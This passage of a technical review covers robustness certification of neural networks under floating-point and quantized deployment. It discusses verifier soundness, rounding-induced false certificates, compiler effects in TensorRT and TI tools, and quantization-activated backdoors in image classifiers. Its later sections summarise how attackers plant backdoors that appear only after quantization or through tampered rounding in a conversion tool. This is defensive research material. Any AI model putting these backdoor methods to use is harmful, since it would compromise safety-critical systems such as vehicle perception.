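A verifier can account for all of its own rounding and still certify the real-valued network rather than the deployed one. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-valued network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce, given its precision, rounding rule and order of operations. On some parallel processors the order varies from run to run, so practically sound bounds must contain the results of every possible order.

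Interval bounds calculated by adding numbers in one order may not contain the result of adding them in another. Take the numbers 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in float32. Adding the ones first gives 2 and then 16,777,218, both exact, so the interval has zero width. Starting with 2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding and gives 16,777,216, which is outside the interval. Some verifiers widen the interval a little at every step, but Szász and colleagues prove that the result of a slightly longer sum can still fall outside it. A verifier could instead look for the order with the lowest result. Adding the largest numbers first does not always find that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard in general.

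They then built sums of this kind into an MNIST classifier. They added a neuron whose output changes when the precision or order of summation differs from the usual environment, and this change activates a part of the network that alters its predictions. One of these networks, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one at a time.

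The table shows which verifiers detected the hidden behaviour in the first 100 test images. Some only propagate bounds, while others combine bounds with a solver or split the problem into smaller parts. The table lists the three order-dependent networks from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Verifier | Precision | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard | Zombori and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
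| MIPVerify | missed | detected | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | detected | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN, 32-bit | missed | detected | missed | missed | not tested |
| β-CROWN, 64-bit | missed | detected | missed | missed | detected |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed | detected |
| DeepPoly | missed | detected | detected | missed | detected |
| RefinePoly | missed | detected | detected | missed | missed |
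| DeepZ | missed | detected | detected | missed | detected |
| RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed | solver error |

Every verifier missed the precision trigger, which activates at a precision other than the one the verifier uses. All of them also missed the hardest order-dependent network. Its neuron adds 512 ones, then adds a large number such as 2²⁴, and then subtracts that number. The usual order gives 512, but adding the large number first gives 0.

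This network is weaker evidence than the others. Szász and colleagues tried eight environments, and none triggered its hidden behaviour, so the certificates were not false in any of them. They argue that a verifier should still detect the behaviour, because it is hard to list all the orders of operations that a complex environment might use.

They offer no practically sound verifier but describe a case in which one is possible. If the order of operations is fixed and known, interval bounds computed with the same order, precision and rounding rule contain the network's actual output.

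### False certificates from an exact certifier

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, isolates the rounding error that arises when the network runs. Murray targets a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. It computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic adds no rounding error. The certifier certifies an input if the margin exceeds L·ε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. Because L is a worst case over all possible inputs, most certified inputs have margin to spare, which might have been enough to absorb the rounding.

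Murray searched near the decision boundary for certified inputs that had an adversarial example inside the certified radius. The search found such inputs for every combination of the three image classifiers and three floating-point formats, stopping after 30 for each combination.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
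| float32 | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

One brightness level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The float32 radii are all less than a thousandth of a level, so an 8-bit image cannot represent changes that small. The largest float16 radius equals a change of about two levels in one pixel.

The next search used ordinary test images and the radii at which Tobler and colleagues evaluated the classifiers (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). Both images in a pair had to have whole-number brightness levels. The search refuted no certificates on the three original float32 networks.

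Murray then acted as an adversary who controls the weights, modifying the MNIST network to add one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and L stays the same. In float32, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes fine detail that the later subtraction cannot restore. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray's search refuted 24 of those certificates at the standard radius.

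Similar changes led to 204 refuted certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates issued. Both networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The search can miss adversarial images, so all three counts are lower bounds.

### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-valued network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. The new certifier accepts an input x if, for every competing class,

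m(x) − L·ε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

Here m(x) is the margin that the running network computes at x. E_x bounds the rounding error at x, and E_ball bounds it at every other input in the perturbation set. The proof needs both terms because it compares two floating-point results through the real-valued network.

The certifier calculates these limits layer by layer:

D_k = α_k · D_(k−1) + β_k.

D_k is an upper bound on the total error after layer k, α_k bounds how much that layer can amplify earlier errors, and β_k bounds the error added by the layer's own rounding. The certifier also checks that no number in the calculation can overflow.

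For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. This limit holds for any order of addition, so a verifier that uses it doesn't have to search for the worst order. For the float32 neuron with 512 ones, it allows an error of about 515 once the final subtraction is included, which covers both 512 and 0. The limit is guaranteed only if the chip computes ordinary sums of products with standard rounding. Murray leaves fused operations and hardware-specific routines to future work.

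The new certifier rejected every certificate the searches had refuted. On the networks with manipulated weights, it certified nothing at the standard radii. The table shows the percentage of test inputs the certifier certified on the original image networks and on three others trained for the study. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements.

| Dataset | Real arithmetic | float32, calculated limits | float32, with measurements |
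|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The last column uses an extra float64 run before deployment to measure how far the float32 activations at x deviate from the float64 values and how large the activations actually are. These measurements replace part of the worst-case calculation.

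With calculated limits, the CIFAR-10 network lost 27 percentage points, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, lost about 1. The difference comes mainly from the size of the input compared with ε, since larger inputs produce larger rounding errors. A 1,280 by 960 colour image from a vehicle camera has 1,200 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at similar brightness its Euclidean length is about 35 times as large. At the same ε, the allowance for rounding would probably exceed the margin of nearly every such image, even if the actual rounding errors were harmless.

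At float16 the certifier certified nothing at all.

### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, also accounts for rounding in the running network. Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, ERAN's version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly's float32 mode performs the whole analysis in float32, and its errors build up from layer to layer. Murray therefore also tested a modified version that analyses the network in float64 and adds an allowance for the network's float32 multiplications. The table gives the percentage of images that were both classified correctly and certified. The float32 results for the Lipschitz method include the measurements.

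| Dataset | Lipschitz, real | Lipschitz, float32 | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, modified float32 | GPUPoly, original float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

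GPUPoly has two advantages in the comparison. Its modified version makes too little allowance for float32 additions, and its perturbation set is a box that fits inside the ball used by the Lipschitz method. The Lipschitz method also has an advantage, because the networks were trained to make Lipschitz certificates succeed. The table shows how much each tool loses by accounting for float32 rounding (neither lost anything at float64), but these advantages prevent it from showing which tool would do better on an ordinary network.

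The Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, after up to about 90 seconds of preparation for each image network. The modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

Murray tested only fully connected ReLU networks. A proof assistant checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. The experiments did not use TensorFlow, a common library for running networks, because its float32 mode replaces extremely small results with zero, which departs from standard floating-point arithmetic. An extension of the theory covers this behaviour but has no machine-checked proof.

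### When rounding matters

Float32 rounding is a minor concern for a network that the manufacturer trained itself. The false certificates on such networks came from images or radii chosen to lie at the edge of robustness. Murray found no false certificates among ordinary test images at standard radii, and certificates that account for rounding prove that most of the original MNIST certificates were valid. Quantization is the larger danger, since Giacobbe and colleagues' 8-bit network violated some certificates even for ordinary test images.

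A manufacturer that buys a perception network from an untrusted supplier could measure normal accuracy and obtain certificates in real arithmetic, yet those certificates could be false at ordinary radii. Checking for suspiciously large weights is not a reliable defence, because Jia and Rinard note that a supplier can spread a factor of 10⁷ over several layers that each multiply by 10. The certificate therefore has to account for the rounding that occurs when the network runs.

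Low precision is also a serious problem, even for ordinary networks. A single rounding in float16 can cause a relative error 8,192 times as large as in float32, and neither Murray's certifier nor the modified GPUPoly could certify anything at float16 precision. Automotive accelerators use float16 and even smaller floating-point formats.

Integer arithmetic avoids part of the problem, because integer sums are the same in every order unless the accumulator overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest using this property even on floating-point hardware. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, the exact sum must be a multiple of the product of those steps. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple removes the error if the error is less than half that product. The certificate must still specify the format, rounding rule and permitted orders of addition for any layer that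 remains in ordinary floating point.

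## What compilers and automotive accelerators change

The compiler largely determines the number formats and the order of addition, so an engineer may not know them yet when proving something about the trained network. NVIDIA's *TensorRT Developer Guide* for the vehicle operating system DRIVE OS (2026) describes how TensorRT's builder turns a network's graph of operations into a program for a particular chip. The builder removes computations that don't affect the output, calculates constants in advance, and reorders and merges operations. For each part of the graph, it then picks a kernel, which is an implementation of one layer or several merged layers.

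### Changes to the graph

Fusion merges operations. For example, the builder can combine a convolution, the batch normalisation after it (a multiplication and an addition with fixed constants) and a ReLU into a single kernel, so the chip no longer writes the intermediate results to memory. Fusion can change the result if it changes which values the chip rounds. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two branches, 2.4 and 3.4 quantization steps. A fused kernel that adds before rounding gets 5.8, which rounds to 6, while a chip that rounds each output first adds 2 and 3 and gets 5.

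The builder also moves quantization operations around the graph so that more of it runs at low precision. Moving one past max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group, doesn't change the result because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. For example, if a group contains 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, in units of the quantization step size, the largest value rounds to 1, and the largest of the rounded values is also 1. With average pooling, the mean of 0.475 rounds to 0, but the mean of the rounded values is 0.75, which rounds to 1. TensorRT therefore moves quantization past max pooling but not past average pooling.

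| Compiler step | Same result, bit for bit? |
|---|---|
| Removing unused operations | Yes |
| Calculating constants in advance | Yes, if the build computer rounds as the chip does |
| Moving quantization past max pooling | Yes |
| Adding integers in another order | Yes, without overflow |
| Fusing a convolution with a ReLU | Yes, if the value between them keeps its precision |
| Rewriting a·s + b·s as (a + b)·s | Not always in floating point |
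| Choosing another floating-point kernel | Usually not |
| Lowering a layer's precision | No |
| Moving a layer to another processor | Only if both do the same arithmetic |

In older TensorRT versions, the builder could also choose each layer's precision for speed. If another precision was faster than the one the engineer preferred, the builder used it by default and only issued a warning. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* states that since version 11.0 the model must specify the precision of every tensor. The DRIVE OS guide for version 11.0.1 still describes the older settings, so an engineer should check which rule a given build follows.

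A layer declared as 32-bit may still multiply less precise numbers. By default, TensorRT allows the TF32 format, which rounds the inputs to each multiplication to float16 precision. Murray's allowance for float32 does not cover this rounding, so a certificate that relies on that allowance holds only if the engineer has switched TF32 off.

Accelerators support a limited set of operations, and the compiler has to assign the rest to other processors. Texas Instruments' *TI TVM User's Guide* (2026) describes the company's adaptation of the open-source compiler TVM for its TDA4x vehicle processors. The company's deep-learning library, TIDL, runs the layers it supports on the accelerator and leaves the others to general-purpose cores. When data passes between the two, the program may have to convert numbers between formats, and the two processors may round differently. A software release can also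 force a network onto a different processor. The DRIVE OS release with TensorRT 11.0.1 does not support execution on NVIDIA's separate deep-learning accelerator, so a network built for that unit has to run on the graphics processor instead.

### Two builds from the same weights

TensorRT chooses kernels by timing the candidates on the chip. If two are almost equally fast, a fluctuation in clock speed or another job on the processor can change which one it picks. Different kernels often add floating-point numbers in different orders, so two builds from the same weights typically do not return identical results.

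An engineer can prevent this with an editable timing cache, a file that records the kernel chosen for each layer and makes the builder choose it again. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing Builder Performance*, the timing cache is specific to the device, the software versions and certain build settings. It therefore does not guarantee the same kernels after a TensorRT upgrade.

Once built, a TensorRT program returns the same output for the same input, except when it has layers that generate random numbers or that write several values to the same position and keep an arbitrary one. If a car processes frames from several cameras as one batch, the output for a frame may also change slightly with its position in the batch or with the other frames in it. A build option removes this dependence for certain layers but can make the network slower.

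TI's tools raise a similar problem earlier, when the engineer sets the number formats. In the support thread *tidl quantization about numparambits and numfeaturebits*, a respondent explains that if either the weights or the activations exceed 8 bits, the others automatically become 16-bit. The respondent recommends 8 bits because the TDA4VM processor performs 8 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2 trillion at 16. In another thread, *processor sdk j721s2 compilation options for prequantized tflite model*, a user asks whether TIDL should compile an already quantized network unchanged or calibrate it again. Recalibration can replace the scales that an existing certificate assumes.

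According to a reply to a user's question, TI's training tool and its deployment software, TIDL, use the same quantization logic, but TI had not tried to make their outputs match exactly. A robustness test on the training tool's quantized network therefore doesn't test the deployed network.

### Integer sums and the rescaling after them

Integer addition has no rounding error, so the order of the additions does not change the result as long as the accumulator can hold every intermediate total. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size. A signed 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of 131,071 such products, while a 3-by-3 convolution over 512 channels adds only 4,608.

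When a sum overflows, the accumulators on some chips wrap around to the other end of the range, and the final total is still correct if it fits within that range. Others saturate at the limit, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. With a limit of 100, the sum 80 + 50 − 60 saturates at 100 after the first addition and ends at 40, but 80 − 60 + 50 gives 70.

Differences return when the chip scales the sum down for the next layer. Suppose the accumulator holds 35 and the multiplier is 0.1. With a 32-bit floating-point multiplier, the product is 3.5, which TensorRT rounds to 4 because it rounds ties to the nearest even number. The closest 16-bit floating-point number to 0.1 is about 0.09998, which gives a product of about 3.499, and that rounds to 3.

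Manufacturers also place the quantization steps differently. TensorRT's INT8 format uses a scale but no zero point. Qualcomm uses a scale and an offset to cover the full range of the data. For activations between 0 and 2, Qualcomm's steps are about 0.008 wide, while TensorRT's are about 0.016 because half of its signed range goes unused. TIDL can restrict scales to powers of two, which lets the chip rescale with a bit shift. A scale of 0.1 then has to become 0.125 or 0.0625, which changes the steps used to round every value in the layer.

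Integer inference can therefore be bit-exact between two chips only if they share the scales, multiplier format, rounding rule and clamping limits, and the network stays in integers throughout. NVIDIA advises against quantizing convolution outputs by default, because the next operation may need higher precision. An "8-bit" network that follows this advice does floating-point work between its integer layers. If two kernels compute 2.4999 and 2.5001 there, the next quantization step rounds them to 2 and 3.

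### Measured differences between platforms

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran the same image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory. For one model and one input, these platforms produced up to 26 different sets of class probabilities. On ordinary processors, the results differed because the platforms used different vector instructions and split the work among cores differently.

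Graphics processors were less repeatable, and 39 of 99 outputs changed when Schlögl and colleagues repeated the run. TensorFlow, the software they used, timed each convolution algorithm once before the first inference and kept the fastest. In 33 sessions on one processor, it chose six different sequences of algorithms, which produced four different outputs. A vehicle that loads a finished TensorRT program avoids this variation because the builder has already chosen the kernels.

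The predicted class rarely changed on natural images. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, an Intel and an AMD processor both recognised a shirt, with confidences of 0.98742348 and 0.98742346. In another, close to the decision boundary, the Intel processor returned "shirt" at 0.50000011 and the AMD processor returned "coat" at 0.49999996. Schlögl and colleagues also cite a report that converting a model to fixed-point integers removes all such deviations. This fits the arithmetic above if every platform rescales the same way.

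Some networks are much more sensitive to a change of processor. *Learning Without Clocks* (2026) reports running an audio network of spiking neurons, which fire when a value crosses a threshold, on two NVIDIA processors with identical inputs and settings. Predictions differed at one or more points in 11 of 99 clips, and the largest difference in a score was 0.18. The thresholds probably amplified tiny rounding differences. Quantization steps are thresholds too, but the rate does not carry over to camera networks because this network processed audio.

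Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, examined how the order of addition affects accuracy under attack. Graphics processors perform some sums in an order that varies between identical runs, so a misclassification may appear only once in thousands of runs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues therefore used gradients to search for an order that causes a misclassification.

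They tested networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. One network classified 316 of 500 attacked nodes correctly in ordinary runs. That fell to 303 when they ran a matrix multiplication, sized to cause errors, on the same processor, and to 298 under the orders the search found. Without an attack on the input, the search lowered the number only from 405 to 402. The effect was also irregular. At a perturbation strength of 0.0001, the order made no difference to the average result for three of the four kinds of input change.

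The paper's abstract puts the largest overestimate of robustness at 4.6%. The text links that figure to the fall from 316 to 303, which is a drop of 4.1%, or 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. The search can miss harmful orders and can also find orders that no real processor would use, so its result may not be the worst-case bound the paper calls it. The risk is smaller for a TensorRT program on a car because most of its layers give identical results when repeated.

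### Faults in model conversion

Some differences have causes other than rounding. *Mind the Gap* (2025) ran 87,840 automatically generated models on several accelerators and compared their outputs with a baseline. It found discrepancies in 0.2% of models on AMD hardware, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei's Ascend and 14.1% on a Mac. One operator apparently computed the wrong result when it padded an image with zeros, and some platforms handled exceptional values such as infinity differently. Generated models contain unusual combinations of operations, so a production detector may trigger far fewer of these faults.

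Converting a network between file formats can also change it without warning. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 reported problems with converters for ONNX, the format through which most networks reach TensorRT. In 33% of the failures, the converter produced a model that computed something different from the original. About 75% of the defects arose while the converter was translating individual operations. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021), which examined phone software, put only 4.1% of conversion faults in the category of unexpected models, while 31.3% involved an unsupported operation.

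These percentages describe reported problems, so they don't measure how often a conversion goes wrong. People are also more likely to report a crash than a small error in the output. *Scalpel* (2025) tested software frameworks made for cars and traced inconsistent outputs to mismatched implementations, precision errors and randomness. It recommends that the frameworks' developers align data representations and quantization with mainstream frameworks.

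### Image preparation and duplicate boxes

A perturbation on the road passes through the vehicle's camera and resizing software before it reaches the tensor that a certificate covers. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) built a benchmark from three image decoders and six resizing modes, three from each of two common libraries, OpenCV and Pillow.

Resizing methods with the same name can produce different images. Suppose software shrinks a black image with a vertical white line, one pixel wide, to a quarter of its width. OpenCV's bilinear mode computes each new pixel from the middle two pixels in a group of four, so a line on an outer pixel disappears. Pillow's bilinear mode averages over a wider area, so the same line leaves a grey pixel with a brightness of about 40 out of 255. A certificate at ε = 8/255 for one of these images does not cover the other.

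Colour conversion can shift the whole image. Cameras often deliver YUV, a format that separates brightness from colour, while most networks train on RGB images. Some YUV formats store black as 16 and white as 235, and others use the full range from 0 to 255. If the vehicle's software assumes the wrong range, black pixels can become 16 levels too bright, twice the limit of ε = 8/255.

After the network has run, the vehicle's software removes duplicate detections. It usually keeps the box with the highest score and discards any other box of the same class that overlaps it too much. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two pedestrians' boxes are both 40 pixels wide and equally high, and one is 13.5 pixels to the right of the other, their overlap is 26.5/53.5, or 0.495, so software with a limit of 0.5 keeps both.

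If rounding in the network moves one box half a pixel closer, the overlap becomes 27/53, or 0.509, and the software deletes a pedestrian's box. The same happens with unchanged boxes if the software adds 1 to every width, as in the mismatch that *SysNoise* measured, because the overlap is then 27.5/54.5, or 0.505. Neither case requires a change in any class score, so a certificate about scores would not rule out either one.

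### Average differences and the worst case

Engineers often accept a build because its outputs on clean images differ very little on average from the original's, but a small average can hide a large error. If the scores of two builds differ by 0.0001 on average over 10,000 images, a difference of 1 on a single image could account for all of it.

Clean images also tend to have large margins. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that a numerical difference is harmless while the margin is large and becomes visible only when it changes the leading class. An attack lowers the margin. If a full-precision model has an adversarial example near a clean image, the margin must fall to zero somewhere on the line between the two images, and near that point a tiny numerical difference can decide the class. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*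 (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can choose inputs that amplify seemingly negligible differences between mathematical libraries. An attacker who controls the weights can make hidden behaviour depend on the chip, which is the subject of *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026).

A tolerance is useful for robustness if it holds over the whole perturbation set. If no score can differ between two builds by more than τ, the margin can differ by at most 2τ, so a certificate for one build with a worst-case margin above 2τ also holds for the other. With a τ of 0.18, the largest difference in the audio example, the margin would have to exceed 0.36. But the largest difference in a sample of images is only a lower bound on τ. Attacks designed to increase the difference between the builds give a better estimate.

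### Replay on the vehicle's hardware

For integer layers, the engineer can require exact agreement with a reference simulator. Some accelerator makers supply one, such as Hailo, which lets engineers evaluate a quantized network on emulation targets. The engineer compares outputs layer by layer, as for an exact certificate, using recorded camera frames and attacked images as inputs. The first layer that differs shows where to look for the cause. Floating-point layers and integer layers that receive their results need a tolerance instead.

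The final comparison has to use the list of detected objects, because a difference within tolerance can still push a score below the detection threshold or delete a box. The recording should include the raw camera frame (before resizing and colour conversion), the network's input tensor and its raw outputs, so that if the lists differ, the engineer can tell whether the cause lies before, inside or after the network.

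This test needs to run on the vehicle's computer rather than a desktop graphics card. TensorRT programs run by default only on the type of device that built them, and NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics* states that DRIVE OS does not support the option that relaxes this restriction. A desktop test therefore uses a separate build, which may use different kernels. The test should use the same batch layout as on the road and run alongside the other software that normally shares the processor.

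The engineer should test and keep the compiled file that will ship, since a rebuild from the same weights may select different kernels. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineer's post about differences between Android neural-network drivers, notes that auditors need to replay a car's decisions exactly, which requires tracking every version of those drivers. The post also describes classification and detection as fairly insensitive to small changes in output. This is consistent with how rarely labels change on natural images, but it cannot be relied on for inputs chosen by an attacker.

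## Attacks that appear only after quantization or compilation

Rounding and compilation usually change a network's predictions only near its decision boundaries, but an attacker who controls the weights or the conversion software can turn these small changes into a deliberate failure. Suppose a carmaker buys a trained network, inspects the full-precision model, and then quantizes and compiles it. The supplier may have planted a backdoor, such as a rule that assigns any image with a white square in the corner to a class the supplier chose. An ordinary backdoor already responds to this trigger in the full-precision model, but a quantization-activated backdoor responds only after quantization, so the carmaker's inspection finds nothing.

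### Many models, one quantized network

Such a backdoor is possible because many full-precision models round to the same quantized network. In the two-input example from the first section, the step was 0.2, so weights between 0.3 and 0.5 became 0.4, and weights between −0.5 and −0.3 became −0.4. Suppose model A has the original weights, 0.46 and −0.34, and model B has 0.31 and −0.49. Both become the same 4-bit network. Before quantization, model A has a margin of 0.08 at the input (0.9, 1.1) and model B has a margin of −0.22, so they give opposite answers.

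An attacker can start with a network whose quantized form contains a backdoor. They then adjust the full-precision weights, without moving any past a rounding boundary, until the full-precision model no longer responds to the trigger.

Even 8-bit rounding may leave enough room for such an attack, because small errors add up when they have the same sign. For example, a neuron might read all 48 values of a white patch, 4 by 4 pixels in three colours, where white is 1. If the largest weight in the layer is 1, the 8-bit step is about 0.008, and rounding moves each weight by at most 0.004. Ordinary rounding errors have random signs and typically change the neuron's sum by about 0.016. An attacker who gives all 48 errors the same sign can change it by up to 0.19, twelve times as much, and later layers can amplify the difference. At 4 bits, the attacker can change the sum by up to 3.4.

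### Backdoors that quantization activates

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, first checked whether quantization activates backdoors by accident. In 40 networks with ordinary backdoors, it changed the backdoor's success rate by only about 10 percentage points on average. They then trained networks to classify images correctly at full precision, with or without the trigger, but to return the attacker's class after quantization whenever the trigger appeared.

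Evans and Tanner (2026) repeated the experiment in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. The table gives the percentage of images with the trigger that each network assigned to the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, about 10% is normal without a backdoor, because one image in ten belongs to that class.

| Dataset and network | Hong, 32 bits | Hong, 8 bits | Hong, 4 bits | Evans and Tanner, 32 bits | Evans and Tanner, 8 bits | Evans and Tanner, 4 bits |
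|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 29 | 31 | 96 | 13 | 13 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 11 | 99 | 100 | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 9 | 97 | 100 | 11 | 86 | 89 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 0.4 | 99 | 100 | 0.8 | 73 | 99 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 22 | 94 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| TinyImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.4 | 97 | 97 | 0.6 | 98 | 99 |

In the original TinyImageNet experiments, the attack's success rate rose from 0.4–22% before quantization to 94–100% after it. The attack was less reliable on CIFAR-10, where 8-bit quantization failed to activate the backdoor in VGG16 in both studies. In the replication, the 73% success rate for VGG16 on TinyImageNet is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 48 points, so the attack must have failed in some of them. Evans and Tanner reused the quantization code of Hong and colleagues, so their replication supports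 the training method but doesn't test it against a different quantizer.

Hong and colleagues also trained networks to fail after quantization without any trigger. In one attack, the accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 10% at 8 bits, which any accuracy test of the quantized network would reveal. Another attack reduced accuracy on a single class from 99% to 0% and left the other classes at 92%, so a tester would need to check each class separately. A third made the network misclassify one chosen image. At 8 bits it succeeded for nine of ten target images on ResNet18, and overall accuracy stayed at 93%. An accuracy test can reveal this failure only if it includes the chosen image.

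Standard conversion software can activate such backdoors too. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, attacked TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's toolkit for phones and embedded devices, and a test release of PyTorch Mobile, a similar toolkit from Facebook. Training for both goals at once was unstable, so they planted an ordinary backdoor and then retrained the full-precision model to ignore the trigger, while keeping the backdoor in the quantized version. After conversion to 8-bit integers, the backdoor succeeded on close to 100% of images with the trigger. Four backdoor detectors found no backdoor in the full-precision models. Google's TFLite team confirmed that adjusting the software could not prevent the attack, because the cause lies in post-training quantization in general.

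The attacker doesn't have to supply the whole model. Hong and colleagues simulated federated learning, in which many participants train a shared network on their own data and send weight updates to a server. When 5 of the 100 participants were malicious, the backdoor's success rate rose from 20% to 81%. An attacker can also interfere with a carmaker's training process by poisoning its driving data.

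### The smallest weight change that alters a prediction

Evans and Tanner also calculated how far the weights must move before a prediction can change. Suppose a layer receives the input vector z, and its output has to move by the vector d before the network returns another class. The smallest change ΔW to the layer's weights that achieves this has the size

‖ΔW‖ = ‖d‖ / ‖z‖,

where size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the last layer of a small test network, the formula gave a minimum of 0.105. A trained change of 0.112 altered the class and one of 0.091 did not. If the attacker can change several layers, the smallest total change can only stay the same or shrink.

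A second result covers changes to all layers at once. A prediction can change only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖,

where γ is the margin, Δθ lists all the weight changes, and L bounds how fast the scores can change as the weights change. Any compression that moves the weights by less than γ/(√2 · L) therefore cannot activate a backdoor on that input.

Evans and Tanner tested this limit on a single image, using a ResNet18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. Pruning compresses a network by setting its smallest weights to zero. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so weight changes smaller than about 0.0032 should not change the class. Removing 10% of the weights stayed within this limit, and the class did not change until 17% were removed. The limit is an estimate, not a guarantee, because they estimated L from the network's slope at its current weights, and the slope may be steeper nearby.

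8-bit quantization can change the weights by far more than the limit allows, so the calculation cannot rule out a backdoor that quantization activates. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, and with a step of 0.001, typical rounding errors would produce a total change of about 1, roughly 300 times the safe amount.

### Dependence on the exact quantizer

An attacker who plants a backdoor during training has to anticipate how the buyer will quantize the model. In *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an attack triggered by quantization itself, in which the quantized network returns the attacker's class for almost every image. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for one quantizer and converted them with others. The table shows the percentage of images for which the attack succeeded.

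| Network trained for | Converted with Q1 | Converted with Q2 (DoReFa-Net) | Converted with Q3 (low-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 85.2 | 51.3 | 83.6 |
| Q2 | 0.1 | 87.0 | 45.3 |
| Q3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.1 |

A buyer who changes the quantizer may disable a backdoor but cannot count on it. A different quantizer disabled the attack almost completely in three of the six cases, but in one it made hardly any difference. Hong and colleagues found that an attack trained for a separate scale in each channel also worked when the buyer used one scale per layer, but an attack trained for one scale per layer did not work when the buyer used a separate scale for each channel. With two quantization methods that limit the effect of outliers, the backdoor still succeeded about 99% of the time at 8 bits. A third method, OMSE, reduced the success rate to about 25%, but it returned to 88% when they turned off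 the method's clipping of activations.

### A conversion tool that chooses the rounding direction

An attacker who controls the conversion tool does not need to predict the quantizer's behavior or tamper with training. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, called QURA. The buyer's full-precision model is clean, but malicious code in the quantization software controls whether each weight is rounded up or down. For example, it may round a weight of 2.3 steps to 3 instead of the usual 2.

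The attack code estimates how each weight's rounding direction affects the backdoor and accuracy on ordinary inputs. It rounds some weights to strengthen the backdoor and the rest to preserve accuracy. It uses only the small set of calibration images that the buyer supplies anyway. On VGG-16, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.8%. In most other tests, the success rate was nearly 100%.

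An attacker who manipulates rounding has less influence over an 8-bit network than a 4-bit one, because rounding a weight up instead of down changes it by a smaller amount. In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues adjusted the rounding with the sole aim of making images with a white square harder to classify. This produced a large gap in accuracy between images with and without the square at 4 bits, but a much smaller gap at 8 bits.

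Inspecting the full-precision model can't detect QURA, because the backdoor doesn't exist until the quantization tool has run. A carmaker is exposed if it downloads a tampered copy of an open-source tool or sends its model to an outside conversion service.

### Inputs that fool only the quantized version

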